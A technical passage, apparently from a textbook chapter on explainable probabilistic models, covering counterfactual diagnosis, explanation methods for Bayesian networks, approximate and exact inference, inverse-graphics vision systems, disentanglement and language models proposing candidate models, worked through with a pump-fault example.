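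Dividing by 0.0213, the probability of the two readings, gives 0.572. The same calculation for a new filter gives 0.291. The remaining 0.137 is the probability that neither repair alone would have been enough. Both faults' triggers fired with probability 0.050, in which case the operator would have needed both repairs. The leak fired with probability 0.087, in which case neither repair would have helped.

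These answers need stronger assumptions than the posterior, which needs only the joint distribution. Predicting how a repair would affect pumps in general also requires causal arrows. The counterfactual further requires knowing how chance would have affected this particular pump if its bearing had been different, which the table of probabilities does not specify.

For example, suppose there are no lasting triggers, and that if a pump's bearing had been sound, a fresh random draw at the rate for its new state would have determined its flow. Inspection records and a randomised trial comparing repaired with unrepaired pumps would look exactly the same as before. But the probability that a sound bearing would have cured the low flow rises from 0.572 to 0.622. Under this mechanism, a worn bearing occasionally prevents a low flow that would otherwise have occurred, which the noisy-OR rules out.

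Whichever mechanism we assume, the causal diagram and the probabilities limit the answer to between 0.572 and 0.639 for the bearing, and between 0.291 and 0.325 for the filter. The noisy-OR gives the lowest value in each case. These ranges are narrow enough for the operator to ignore. In other models they can be wide, and a program that reports a single counterfactual probability should then report the range too.

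### Diagnosis as a counterfactual question

Richens, Lee and Johri (2020) argue in *Improving the accuracy of medical diagnosis with causal machine learning* that doctors look for the disease that is causing a patient's symptoms, whereas diagnostic programs identify the disease the patient is most likely to have. Their example is an elderly smoker with chest pain, nausea and fatigue. Emphysema is common among such patients, so its posterior probability is high. But it is unlikely to be causing these symptoms, so a good doctor would think of angina instead.

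They propose two measures for ranking diseases. The expected disablement of a disease is the number of the patient's symptoms we would expect to disappear if a doctor cured only that disease. Its expected sufficiency is the number we would expect to remain if every other cause were switched off. If we treat the pump's low flow and vibration as its symptoms, and the 5% rate of vibration without wear as another leak, the expected disablement is 1.31 symptoms for the bearing and 0.29 for the filter. The bearing scores above 1 because repairing it would probably stop the vibration as well. A disease that can cause none of the symptoms scores zero, however probable it is.

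Richens and colleagues compared these measures with the posterior on a single noisy-OR model of hundreds of diseases, symptoms and risk factors, using numbers supplied by doctors and epidemiologists. The test cases were 1,671 vignettes, short descriptions of imaginary patients, which a separate panel of doctors wrote and checked without reference to the model. Forty-four other doctors each diagnosed at least 50 vignettes, listing an average of 2.58 candidate diseases for each. The algorithms gave lists of the same length for the same vignettes, and a diagnosis counted as correct if the true disease was on the list.

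| Diagnosis by | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Doctors | 71.40% |
| Model, diseases ranked by posterior | 72.52% |
| Model, diseases ranked by expected sufficiency | 77.26% |

The counterfactual ranking equalled or beat 33 of the 44 doctors. Since both rankings used the same disease model, the gain came entirely from computing a different quantity from it. Most of the gain was lower down the list. First-place accuracy rose by only 2.5%, while misses on lists of more than five diseases fell by about 30%. The counterfactual ranking placed the true disease higher in 24.7% of all vignettes and lower in 1.9%. For very rare diseases, it ranked the true disease higher in 32.9% of vignettes.

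This is good evidence that the choice of query matters, but weaker evidence for counterfactual reasoning itself. The new measures also count symptoms, so they favour diseases that explain several at once, and some of the improvement may come from that. Expected disablement and expected sufficiency performed almost identically, so the test gives no reason to prefer either. The patients were imaginary, but the doctors could also read free-text notes, which may have put the algorithms at a slight disadvantage. The original article declared no competing interests. An *Author Correction* by Richens, Lee and Johri (2021) replaced this with a statement that all three were employees of Babylon Health, and made the data and code public.

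### Kinds of explanation

Lacave and Díez sort explanation methods for Bayesian networks by what they explain. An explanation of the evidence gives values of the unobserved variables that account for the observations, such as "worn bearing, clear filter". An explanation of the model shows what the network contains, as a diagram or in sentences such as "a blocked filter usually lowers the flow". An explanation of the reasoning shows how the program got from the readings to the conclusion, as the ledger does. Such an explanation may also cover why the program did not reach a conclusion the user expected. In 2002, Lacave and Díez judged that none of the existing methods was satisfactory for end users. No method for Bayesian networks took account of what the user already knew or offered a real dialogue.

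Derks and de Waal (2021), in *A Taxonomy of Explainable Bayesian Networks*, add explanations of decisions, which show users whether they know enough to act. One is the same-decision probability, the chance that a decision would stand if the user learned the value of an unobserved variable. Suppose the operator has noticed only the low flow and will treat the filter as blocked if that is more likely than not. P(B) is 0.721, so the operator treats it as blocked. A check for vibration would have a 19% chance of finding it, which would reverse the decision, and an 81% chance of not finding it, which would raise P(B) to 0.805. The same-decision probability is therefore 0.81. Whether the check is worth making also depends on its cost. *Motivating explanations in Bayesian networks using MAP-independence* (2022) applies a similar test to the best explanation, checking whether any value of an unobserved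 variable would change it. Finding vibration would change it here, so a good account of the diagnosis should mention that nobody has checked for vibration.

Researchers have long disagreed about how much an explanation of the evidence should include. The most probable explanation gives a value to every unobserved variable, even irrelevant ones, and it can change just because the modeller divides one value into several. *Most Relevant Explanation in Bayesian Networks* (Yuan, Lim and Lu, 2014) retells an example about a Mr Smith, who probably went hiking on his holiday if he was healthy and stayed at home if he wasn't. The evidence is that he was alive after the holiday. If the model has one value for "hiking", the most probable explanation is that he was healthy and went hiking. If the modeller splits "hiking" into 100 equally likely trails, each trail is so improbable that the most probable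 explanation is instead that he was unhealthy and stayed at home. The probability that he was healthy is 84% in both versions.

Yuan and colleagues propose the most relevant explanation instead. It may leave variables out, and it maximises what they call the generalised Bayes factor:

GBF(x; e) = [ P(x | e) / (1 − P(x | e)) ] ÷ [ P(x) / (1 − P(x)) ]

This is the factor by which the evidence multiplies the odds of the explanation x, so its logarithm is the weight of evidence. For the pump with both readings, "worn bearing", which leaves the filter unspecified, scores 67. "Both faults" scores 44, "worn bearing and clear filter" 32 and "blocked filter" 5. The most relevant explanation is just "worn bearing", which is the answer a mechanic would probably give. Derks and de Waal report a similar result for a small textbook network about a patient who is short of breath. The most probable explanation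 included smoking, but also seemingly irrelevant values for a visit to Asia and an x-ray. The most relevant explanation was bronchitis alone.

The generalised Bayes factor can give a high score to an improbable explanation if the evidence makes it much more probable than it was. In the pump example, "both faults" scores higher than "worn bearing and clear filter", although its posterior is 0.183 and the other's is 0.598. Users who read the ranking as a list of what is probably wrong will be misled, so a program should print each explanation's posterior beside its score.

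In *Explanation Trees for Causal Bayesian Networks* (2012), Nielsen, Pellet and Elisseeff argue that an explanation should take account of the causal arrows whenever the network has them. Yuan and colleagues prefer a method that also works without them, since in many fields nobody has established what causes what. They point out that people who ask "why" do not always want a cause. Someone asked why she believes it rained last night may cite the wet grass.

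*A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) converts a classifier into an equivalent logical function, from which a program can compute exact reasons for each decision. Suppose the pump program reports a worn bearing whenever P(W) exceeds 0.5, which happens only when the flow is low and the pump vibrates. (Vibration with normal flow gives 0.399.) A sufficient reason is a minimal set of readings that guarantees the decision whatever the other readings are. The sufficient reason for a report of wear is both readings together. For a pump with normal flow and no vibration, either reading alone guarantees that the program will not report wear, so both would have to change to reverse the decision.

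The conversion takes the most computation. In *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers*, Zhang and Darwiche (2026) present a faster algorithm for it that also handles more than two classes. They note that methods that only query a classifier from outside scale better but give approximate explanations, without the same guarantees. The exact reasons, however, concern only the decision, so a pump with a probability of 0.501 could get exactly the same reason as one with 0.999.

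*BayesL* (2025) defines a formal language for querying a Bayesian network. A user can ask for the probability of one variable given others, for the most probable explanation, or for how some variables mediate a dependence between others. This could help an auditor run the same precise queries on every version of a model.

Researchers have also applied the weight of evidence to post-hoc explanations. SHAP and LIME (which fits a simple model around a single prediction) usually rely on random sampling, so they can give different answers when run twice. In *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence*, Conti, Daka and colleagues (2026) run such a method many times on one input and count how often it selects the same features. They convert the count into a weight of evidence for the hypothesis that those features are the relevant ones. They prove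 that when the hypothesis comes from the method's own average, the weight tends to infinity as the variation between runs disappears. A high score of this type therefore shows that the method is consistent but not that it is right about the network, which is why they also allow hypotheses from domain knowledge. The pump's ledger passes any such consistency test, since exact arithmetic gives the same result every time.

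### When a program cannot list every state

Twenty possible faults give more than a million states, and 300 give about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Programs can often avoid listing every state by using the missing arrows. The jointree algorithm, a standard method of exact inference, groups the variables into overlapping clusters and passes tables of numbers between them. Zhang and Darwiche note that its running time grows exponentially with the size of the largest cluster, so inference may be easy for a chain of a thousand variables but infeasible for a hundred densely connected ones. Special structure in a model can also reduce the computation. The formula that Richens and colleagues derive for their noisy-OR model has one term for each subset of the symptoms that are present, so a patient with ten symptoms requires 1,024 terms, however many diseases the model contains.

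There is probably no method that is fast for every network. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard, so a program that did it quickly in every case could also quickly solve a huge class of problems for which nobody has found a fast method. The proof turns a logical formula into a network. Each true-or-false variable becomes a fair coin, and further nodes compute the formula from the coins, ending in a node that is true when the whole formula is true. The probability that this last node is true is above zero exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula, and no known method can quickly determine whether one exists for every formula. In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed that even approximating the probabilities to within a fixed error is NP-hard in general. These results concern the worst case, and many practical networks are much easier.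 But a large model will often need an approximation, which can be wrong about what the model implies.

This complicates the claim that explanations from an explicit model are faithful. If a program approximates P(B) as 0.30 and reports 0.30, it has reported its computation accurately. But the user will assume that 0.30 follows from the stated priors and likelihoods, which actually give 0.362. The variables still have their stated meanings, and nothing in the explanation reveals the error.

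**Sampling.** The simplest method, already described for the pump program, keeps only the runs that match the readings. If about 21 of 1,000 runs match, the estimate of P(B) has a standard error of about 0.10. Reducing this to 0.01 takes roughly 109,000 runs. With thirty readings instead of two, hardly any runs would match. Markov chain Monte Carlo wastes less computation. It moves from state to state, usually changing a few variables at a time, by rules that make it visit each state in proportion to its posterior probability in the long run.

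Both methods approach the exact posterior as the number of samples grows, so a user can get a more accurate answer by running them longer. However, Markov chain Monte Carlo may need a very long run. Suppose two quite different sets of faults each explain the readings well, and every state between them is extremely improbable. The chain may then spend hours near one set without reaching the other. Its estimates will look stable, but the explanation will omit a plausible alternative. Starting several chains from different states is a sensible precaution, though it can't guarantee that one of them will find the alternative.

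**Variational inference.** This method replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution and adjusts it until it fits as closely as possible. A common choice treats the unknown variables as independent of each other. For the pump with both readings, the best-fitting distribution of this form, by the usual measure of fit, gives these results:

| Quantity | Exact | Variational |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked filter | 0.362 | 0.303 |
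| Worn bearing | 0.780 | 0.868 |
| Filter only | 0.180 | 0.040 |
| Both faults | 0.183 | 0.263 |
| Blocked filter, if the bearing is sound | 0.817 | 0.303 |

The first two rows are close enough that an operator might never notice the error, but the last row is badly wrong. In the exact posterior, ruling out the bearing makes the filter the most likely cause. In the approximation, it leaves the filter's probability unchanged, because the method treats the two faults as independent. More computing time doesn't help, since this is already the best approximation of that type. A program that uses this method should therefore not generate "if not this, then that" explanations from the approximate posterior. It could get the right answer by entering "sound bearing" as new evidence and running inference again.

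In **amortised inference**, a neural network learns to guess the posterior in one pass. The developers simulate many cases from the explicit model, so they know the true causes of each, and train the network to predict the causes from the data. Training is slow, but each answer afterwards is nearly instant. The network tends to be most accurate on the kinds of data that the simulations often produce. Low flow with vibration occurs in only 2% of simulated pumps, so an error there adds little to the average error that training reduces. On readings unlike any in the simulations, the network's guess could be almost anything.

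The effect on explanations is more serious than a loss of accuracy. If the system takes its posterior from the network and its ledger from the explicit model, the ledger describes a calculation the system never performed. That makes the ledger a post-hoc explanation, and Rudin's objections to such explanations apply. Tests on simulated data can show whether the network is reliable on average, but not whether its posterior for this pump is correct.

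When the model's probabilities are quick to compute, the program can correct the network's errors by treating its output as a proposal and drawing candidate explanations from it. Each candidate gets a weight equal to its prior times its likelihood, divided by the probability with which the network proposed it. If the network proposed "filter only" 4% of the time when the posterior gives it 18%, each such proposal would get about 4.5 times the average weight to compensate. With enough samples, the result approaches the exact posterior, as long as the network sometimes proposes every state that the posterior allows. The stated model then determines the answer again, and the network mainly affects the speed of the computation. A few very large weights are a sign that the network has nearly missed something important, but the weights give no warning about a state it never proposes.

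### Models restricted so that inference stays exact

One can also avoid approximation by restricting the model. A probabilistic circuit represents a distribution as a network of additions and multiplications. The inputs to each multiplication must have no variables in common, and the inputs to each addition must all have the same variables. Under these rules, a program can compute the probability of any set of observations in one pass, in time proportional to the size of the circuit.

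The pump model fits in a very small circuit. With both readings entered, it computes

0.05 × 0.90 × (0.10 × 0.863 + 0.90 × 0.314) + 0.95 × 0.05 × (0.10 × 0.804 + 0.90 × 0.02) = 0.0213

The first half covers a worn bearing and comes to 0.0166. Dividing this by the total gives P(W) = 0.780, as before. When each addition joins mutually exclusive alternatives, as here, the program can also find the most probable explanation by taking the larger alternative instead of the sum. That gives 0.0127, or 0.598 after dividing by the total.

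A compiler can translate a Bayesian network that people have already written into a circuit. This only has to be done once, and the circuit then gives fast, exact answers to every later question. All the variables keep their meanings, so this is the best case for faithful explanation. But the circuit for a densely connected network may be too large to build.

Alternatively, an algorithm can learn the circuit directly from data and keep it to a manageable size. The circuit's answers are exact for the distribution it has learned, but its additions usually correspond to hidden groupings that the algorithm found and no person defined. Such a circuit is closer to a deep generative model than to an explicit one. If the data included a column for wear, it can give the exact probability of a worn bearing given the readings. A program can also compute an exact ledger from it. But it can't explain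 how wear lowers the flow, because no part of it represents that mechanism.

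## Modelling images and other raw data

The pump program receives readings that already have names. Suppose the flow meter is an old dial photographed by a camera. The program then gets a million pixels, no single one of which indicates low flow. An explicit model must give the probability of the whole photograph for each position of the needle, and the program must search for the position that best explains the photograph.

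Both steps are hard. Suppose the needle is a black line 100 pixels long and one pixel wide on a white dial, and the modeller assumes that each pixel is wrong independently with probability 1%. If the program draws the needle one pixel to the side of its true position, 200 pixels disagree with the photograph. Each divides the likelihood by 99, so the guess scores about 10³⁹⁹ times worse than the correct one. A guess 50 pixels away also gets 200 pixels wrong and scores the same, so the search cannot use the score to tell that the nearer guess was almost right. The independence assumption is also false. A patch of glare changes thousands of pixels together, and a model that counts each one as separate evidence can assign a probability close to 1 to a wrong reading.

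The search also grows quickly with the number of objects. The pose of a rigid object, meaning its position and orientation, takes six numbers. With 20 values for each, there are 64 million poses for one object and about 10³⁹ combinations for five. Touch sensors raise similar difficulties. *BayesContact* (2026), which estimates poses from vision and touch, points out that the likelihood of a contact reading is difficult to write as a formula because the reading depends on the object's geometry, the robot's motion and the physics of contact. It uses a renderer or physics simulator to predict the observation for each candidate pose, then scores how well the prediction matches the actual observation with a surrogate likelihood, which substitutes for the true one.

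### Characters as pen strokes

Handwriting is a convenient test case because we know how people produce it. *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2015) models characters as small programs for moving a pen. The method is called Bayesian Program Learning (BPL).

To invent a character, BPL samples the number of strokes and the number of sub-strokes in each, a sub-stroke being a movement between brief pauses of the pen. It picks the sub-strokes from a learned library, where each choice depends on the one before, and gives them a shape and size. Every stroke then starts independently, or at the beginning, at the end or somewhere along an earlier stroke. These choices define the character type ψ. To produce one drawing θ of that type, BPL adds some tremor to the strokes, warps the whole figure slightly and inks the pixels of an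 image I. For M drawings of one character, the joint distribution is

P(ψ, θ₁…θ_M, I₁…I_M) = P(ψ) Π P(I_m | θ_m) P(θ_m | ψ), with the product over m = 1…M

The probabilities come from Omniglot, a dataset of 1,623 characters from 50 writing systems that includes recordings of the pen movements. A fast routine proposes ways to divide a new image into strokes, and the program refines the most promising by optimisation and local search. To decide whether a second image shows the same character, it refits these strokes to that image and computes P(I₂ | I₁).

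In the main test, people and programs saw one example of an unfamiliar character and had to find its match among 20 characters from the same alphabet. Random guessing would be wrong 95% of the time.

| | Errors after training on 30 alphabets | Errors after training on 5 alphabets (two versions) |
|---|---|---|
| BPL | 3.3% | 4.3%, 4.0% |
| People | 4.5% | |
| Siamese network, designed to compare pairs of images | 8.0% | |
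| Standard convolutional network | 13.5% | 24.0%, 22.3% |
| Hierarchical deep model | 34.8% | |

The comparison with the networks is not quite equal, since BPL learned from the pen recordings as well as the images. But Lake and colleagues also tested weakened versions of BPL. One that had to draw each character as a single stroke had an error rate of 14.0%, about the same as the standard network, so dividing characters into parts accounts for much of BPL's advantage.

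Neural networks later achieved lower error rates, often on easier tests. *The Omniglot challenge* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2019) reviewed three years of results and found that many researchers had asked networks to distinguish characters from different alphabets, and had rotated the training characters to create extra ones. Prototypical networks, a leading method, had an error rate of 4.0% on this version but 13.7% on the original, and about 30% with only five training alphabets. One network reached 1.5% within alphabets, after training with extra characters and distorted images. There had been less progress on the other four tasks, which include drawing new examples and inventing new characters, and no new algorithm had attempted all five. The review adds that the measured human error rate is probably too high, because participants answered quickly and had no incentive to be accurate.

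*A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021) still credited BPL with the best result on the within-alphabet test when training used no altered images. *Abstracted Gaussian Prototypes for True One-Shot Concept Learning* (2024) describes deep networks as close to optimal on one-shot classification. It also objects that the Omniglot challenge allows prior training and elaborate built-in knowledge, so success does not amount to learning from one example alone. This objection is fair as a point about learning, but the built-in knowledge also makes BPL's answers readable, since a "stroke" in the program means a movement of a pen.

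BPL explains an image with a ranked list of ways to draw it, including the order and direction of the strokes. Lake and colleagues tested whether these were realistic by showing judges pairs of films in which a person and BPL drew the same character. The judges picked out the machine 59% of the time, and 71% when the program's prior on stroke order and direction was random. So the reconstructions are fairly lifelike, though one often cannot tell from a finished character the order in which somebody drew it.

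The list of alternatives can suggest more uncertainty than the model's scores support. In one published example, the two best reconstructions have log-probabilities of −505 and −593. Assuming natural logarithms, the first is about 10³⁸ times as probable as the second, so the model gives practically no weight to the alternatives. Part of the reason may be that BPL, like the needle model, treats pixels as independent given the strokes.

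BPL also has no variables for symmetry, parallel lines or optional parts. It can show that a 7 has a crossbar, but not that the character would still be a 7 without it.

### Outlines and overlapping letters

Websites used to block automated visitors with CAPTCHAs, images of distorted letters that often ran into each other. A program that cuts the image into letters before identifying them fails on these, because the right places to cut depend on what the letters are. *A generative model for vision that trains with high data efficiency* (2017) describes how Dileep George and colleagues at the company Vicarious dealt with this problem using the Recursive Cortical Network (RCN). Although its name suggests a neural network, RCN is a probabilistic generative model.

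RCN separates contour from surface. One set of variables builds a letter's outline from fragments, each of which can shift a little as long as neighbouring fragments stay joined. Another set fills in colour and texture. A letter learned in black on white therefore keeps the same shape variables when it appears in red on green. Vicarious contrasts this with most convolutional networks and variational autoencoders, which assume very little about objects and model the image as a whole.

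To read an image, RCN passes messages up from the edges to find candidate letters, and back down to work out which edges each candidate would account for. It then looks for the set of letters that best accounts for all the edges together. For example, an "r" that touches an "n" looks much like an "m". If the program accepts the "m", the edges no longer support a separate "r" and "n", just as accepting one fault can explain away another. George and colleagues report that RCN did better than deep networks on a benchmark of text in photographs, with 300 times less training data.

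The explanation is a map of the image that shows which letters are present, which edges belong to each, and where one letter hides part of another. The letters have names, but the fragments at the model's intermediate level, between edges and letters, can be described only by their shape.

RCN models the outlines of characters but not the pen strokes that produce them, which limits its performance on Omniglot. Its error rate on the original one-shot test was 7.3%, the lowest of the newer methods but more than twice BPL's. The new examples it drew of a character varied too little, which Lake and colleagues take as a sign that the model fails to capture some of the ways people vary their writing. It would probably also struggle with things that have no stable outline, such as gravel or fur. George told Jefferson Public Radio (2017) that RCN replicates only some aspects of how brains work.

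### Rendering a guess and comparing it with the image

Computer graphics turns a description of objects into a picture. Inverse graphics searches for the description that would have produced a given picture. *3DP3* (Gothoskar, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, 2021) applies inverse graphics to objects on a table, using a camera that records depth as well as colour.

Their model learns the shape of each type of object from a few depth images and stores it as a grid of small cubes. A tree of objects, called a scene graph, records which object rests on which. Five objects allow 1,296 such trees. If one object rests on another, two of their faces are nearly flush under the prior, and the gap between them has a standard deviation of one centimetre. Otherwise the object may have any position and orientation.

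To score a scene, the program renders the depth image that the camera should have recorded, and converts both images into points in space. Let K be the number of rendered points, n the number of them within a distance r of an observed point y, and v the volume of a ball of radius r. B is the volume of the scene, and C the probability that a point is a stray. Then

p(y | scene) = C / B + (1 − C) n / (K v)

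The formula gives little or no penalty for an error smaller than r, and only a limited penalty for a stray point. This avoids the worst problem with the needle, but the formula still multiplies the terms for each point together as if the points were independent.

The search starts from poses estimated by DenseFusion, a neural network. Markov chain Monte Carlo then proposes moving an object, or changing what it rests on, and accepts or rejects each proposal according to the model. On 2,949 real test images, 3DP3 was accurate to within half a centimetre more often than DenseFusion for 17 of 21 types of object, equally often for one, and less often for two cans and a mug. For scissors, the share of accurate poses rose from 20% to 69% with rendering alone, and to 75% once the program also inferred contacts. With a tolerance of two centimetres the two systems were nearly equal, so the gain is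 mostly in precision, which matters when a robot has to grip an object.

The explanation consists of the objects, their poses and what each rests on. A user can also look at the rendered scene and see which points it fails to explain. But 3DP3 was given the number and types of the objects in the test, so it could explain where the scissors were but not why an object should be identified as scissors. Its model allows two solid objects to pass through each other and does not require a pile to be stable. It ran about 20 times slower than DenseFusion, and it was not always more accurate when one object partly hid another. In synthetic scenes with a half-hidden sugar box, 3DP3 was accurate to half a centimetre in 2% of cases and DenseFusion in 6%.

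Newer systems don't require known shapes. In *GenMatter*, Li, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) describe moving matter as small blobs called particles, grouped into clusters that each move as a nearly rigid body. They showed 150 people short films of moving dots and asked whether two of the dots belonged to the same object. The model's answers closely matched people's across 27 films (r² = 0.86), but the fit fell to 0.35 or 0.41 without the clusters. In one film with slow movement, 84% of people wrongly answered "same object", as did the model in 88% of runs. The model is therefore predictable in an unusual way, because someone who knows human vision can anticipate this mistake.

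GenMatter can explain that certain particles belong together because they turn together. It can't identify the group as a dog, since "cluster" means only "moves as one". Tracking gets worse when an object is completely hidden behind another, and the fixed number of particles makes it hard to handle objects that enter or leave the scene. More importantly for explanation, the model does not start from pixels. Pretrained networks first estimate depth and motion, and GenMatter treats these estimates as data. The depth estimates were sometimes unreliable on camouflaged objects. The model's noise terms can absorb small errors of this type, but a large error will appear in the explanation as a fact about the scene.

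*Infer3D* (Kiruga, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) goes further and puts neural networks inside the generative model. One network turns a list of numbers, called the latent code, into an ordinary picture of an object. A second network converts the picture into a three-dimensional shape, and a renderer draws that shape from a chosen camera position. To match a photograph, the program starts with 600 combinations of code and camera position, adjusts them and discards the worst as it goes. Without the second network, the search could settle on flat shapes that match the photograph from only one side.

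Infer3D did better than a direct network on photographs of fire hydrants from unfamiliar angles, scoring 18.5 decibels against 15.7 on a standard measure of image similarity. It did slightly worse on familiar angles. For the hydrants, the search also used the true depth of the scene, which a user would not normally have, but in a separate test without it Infer3D still scored 17.5. Processing an unfamiliar image takes minutes instead of a fraction of a second. The system can report that the hydrant was viewed from above, because the camera position has a stated meaning, but it can't explain why the hydrant has that shape, because the latent code has no stated meaning.

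### When a network proposes and an explicit model scores

BPL and 3DP3 both use a fast procedure to propose causes and an explicit model to evaluate them, a combination that is now common. *Diffusion-based Inverse Model of a Distributed Tactile Sensor for Object Pose Estimation* (2026) trains a diffusion model to propose estimates of an object's pose from touch sensor data. An explicit observation model then heavily penalises estimates that are physically inconsistent with the contact. The diffusion model's estimates were closer to the true pose than those from a local search.

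The explainable part of a hybrid's answer is the comparison between candidates. Suppose a network proposes two poses for a bowl, one upright on a table and the other tilted and hovering two centimetres above it. The program can show how much the prior on contacts favours the upright pose, and which depth points each pose leaves unexplained. It can't show why the network proposed these two poses rather than others. If both are wrong, the explanation of why one scored higher may still be clear and accurate.

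Any network output that is never checked against the generative model stays unexplained. *Differentiable Inverse Graphics for Zero-shot Scene Reconstruction and Robot Grasping* (2026) first detects and outlines the objects, then fits an ellipsoid to each, and finally adjusts the scene and the object meshes by rendering. An object that the detector misses will probably never reach the renderer. Infer3D has a faster mode that searches only when an image looks unfamiliar and otherwise uses the direct network's output. On a stream with 10% unfamiliar images, this cuts the average time to 19 seconds, but most of the answers then come from the network alone.

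The explicit model can cover more of the answer if more of the unknowns are variables in it. *Bayesian Active Object Recognition and 6D Pose Estimation from Multimodal Contact Sensing* (2026) infers an object's type and pose together from touch. For each candidate, a function gives the distance from the fingertip to the object's surface, which should be zero at a contact. The system can therefore explain "this is a mug" by the contacts that fit a mug and not a box. It assumes the object rests on a table of known height and does not move during exploration. If the finger pushes the mug, later contacts will mislead the system, but a user who has read the assumptions can see why.

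### Variables learned without labels

Writing a renderer takes work, and for many kinds of data nobody knows how to write one. A variational autoencoder learns the whole generative process instead. A decoder network turns latent variables z into an image x, and an encoder network guesses z from x. Training adjusts both to maximise

E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

where q is the encoder's guess and E averages over it. The left-hand term rewards codes from which the decoder can rebuild the image. The KL term penalises guesses that stray far from the prior p(z). Welling, who developed the method with Diederik Kingma, describes the encoder as approximately inverting the generative model. A designer can add a named variable such as a disease, which training treats as observed for labelled scans and as latent for the others. The remaining components of z get whatever roles training gives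 them.

Researchers hoped these roles would be meaningful. In a disentangled representation, each variable corresponds to one factor in the world, such as the position of the pump's needle or the brightness of the photograph. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that unlabelled data alone cannot guarantee a disentangled representation.

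The dial shows why. Let a be the needle's position and b the brightness, both scaled to be independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Define two mixtures:

u = (a + b) / √2 and v = (a − b) / √2

The variables u and v are also independent and normal, with mean 0 and variance 1. A decoder that converts u and v back to a and b and then draws the dial produces the same distribution of photographs as a decoder that starts from a and b, so no number of photographs can show which decoder is right. But changing u changes both the needle's position and the brightness, so u is useless as an explanation of either.

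The theorem extends this to any two or more independent variables with a probability density, normal or not. Locatello's thesis, *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021), describes the general construction, in which a change in any one original variable changes all the new ones. Disentanglement is still possible under the theorem, but it depends on assumptions about the model and the data that the photographs cannot confirm. In their experiments, Locatello and colleagues could not find a way to pick out the well-disentangled models without labels. The longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that different measures of disentanglement do not always agree. Disentanglement also did not seem to reduce the number of examples needed for later tasks.

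Later identifiability results show what extra information would be enough. Ilyes Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues proved in 2020 that a variational autoencoder can recover the true variables if it is also given something that changes their distributions sufficiently, such as the time or the place. Suppose the camera also records whether it is day or night, and the variance of the brightness is 1 by day and 4 by night, while the needle's behaviour doesn't change. The covariance of u and v is half the difference between the variances of a and b, so it is 0 by day and −1.5 by night. At night a and b are still independent but the mixtures are not, which rules the mixtures out. Locatello and colleagues showed in the same year that pairs of images can also help if the two images in each pair share some of their factors, as do two photographs taken a second apart in which only the needle has moved.

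These theorems have their own conditions, and they recover the variables only up to order and scale. They can separate the needle from the brightness, but a person still has to look at the results to decide which is which.

### How a flexible likelihood can take over

A model can fail to use a variable even when its designer has labelled it. Suppose a designer adds a labelled variable for the dial reading and leaves everything else about the photograph x to a neural decoder with a latent code z, so that the likelihood is p(x | reading, z). If z can control only lighting and dirt, a photograph of a needle at 35 litres a minute is strong evidence for a reading of 35. But if z is flexible enough to draw the needle anywhere, the decoder can produce the same photograph from a reading of 60 and a suitable z. In the extreme case, every reading explains the photograph equally well. The weight of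 evidence for low flow is then 0 decibans, and the probability of low flow stays at its prior of 0.112, even if the needle clearly points to 35.

The decoder may still draw perfect dials, so good pictures are no evidence that the named variable has any effect. The designer can check by holding z fixed and changing the reading, which should move the needle but leave the lighting the same. Training with labelled photographs makes this more likely, as does using a code with too few numbers to describe a needle. Infer3D has a milder version of the problem. For photographs taken through a fisheye lens, it fits named quantities such as the focal length, but also a neural correction for any remaining distortion. The focal length explains less of the distortion when the correction accounts for more of it.

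A designer can't simply remove the flexible part, because a rigid model of the dial will misread the needle when glare falls across the glass. A reasonable approach is to add named variables for the disturbances that matter most, such as glare and camera angle, and to limit what the neural part can change. Large neural likelihoods also have other uses, such as classifying images with a diffusion model by comparing how well each label accounts for them, but their scores can be unreliable on unfamiliar images. A label chosen this way is also the only account of the image the model gives, unless it has other variables with stated meanings.

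## Using language models to write the model or feed it evidence

An engineer has to choose the pump model's variables and probabilities, and somebody has to enter each reading under the right name. Engineers' time is expensive, and much of what a company knows about its pumps is in technicians' notes. A language model can draft the pump model and convert the notes into readings. It can also turn a table of probabilities into a paragraph for the operator.

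Each of these uses can make the system opaque again. When a language model proposes the structure, people can read the result but may not know which alternatives are missing. When it converts text into evidence, the calculation treats any misreading as an observation. When it writes up the answer, it may give reasons that played no part in the calculation.

### Proposing candidate models

Murphy's system, the Model Discovery Agent (MDA), uses a language model only to propose candidates. Ordinary numerical software fits them, weights them, chooses the experiments and makes the predictions. One of its tests, ChemBench, asks for a formula that predicts the speed of a simulated enzyme reaction. The system can set seven inputs: the concentrations of four substances, the amount of enzyme, the temperature and the acidity. MDA then works as follows:

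1. It starts with three measurements and a pool of nine textbook formulas, to which the language model (GPT-5.6 Luna) adds up to 12 more.
2. It fits the constants in each formula to the measurements and gives each formula a weight.
3. It finds the experiment on which the formulas disagree most, taking their weights into account, and runs it.
4. It refits the formulas and checks how well the best one matches the data. Only if the match is poor does it ask the language model for six new formulas, supplying the data, the formulas already tried and their errors.
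5. It drops the formulas with the lowest weights and returns to step 3, until it has made 22 further measurements.

The weights approximate the same Bayesian score that structure learning uses. For N measurements, a formula with C constants and a total squared error of RSS has

BIC = N log(RSS / N) + C log N

and its weight is proportional to exp(−BIC / 2). With 15 measurements, an extra constant that doesn't improve the fit divides the weight by √15, or about 3.9. To pay for itself, the constant has to reduce the squared error by about a sixth.

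For a possible experiment a, the disagreement in step 3 is the weighted variance of the predictions:

V(a) = Σ w(m) [prediction of m − average prediction]², with the sum over the formulas m

If the two pump models that passive data could not distinguish have equal weights, V is 0 for fitting clean filters and about 0.11 for deliberately blocking a filter. MDA would therefore block the filter.

The check in step 4 is necessary because Bayes' rule only divides the weight among the formulas in the pool. If all of them are bad, the least bad one can still get nearly all the weight. In one ChemBench run, the fit was inadequate after 6 measurements and again after 15. The language model's second set of proposals included a formula that sharply reduced the error.

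### Enzymes, glucose and neurons

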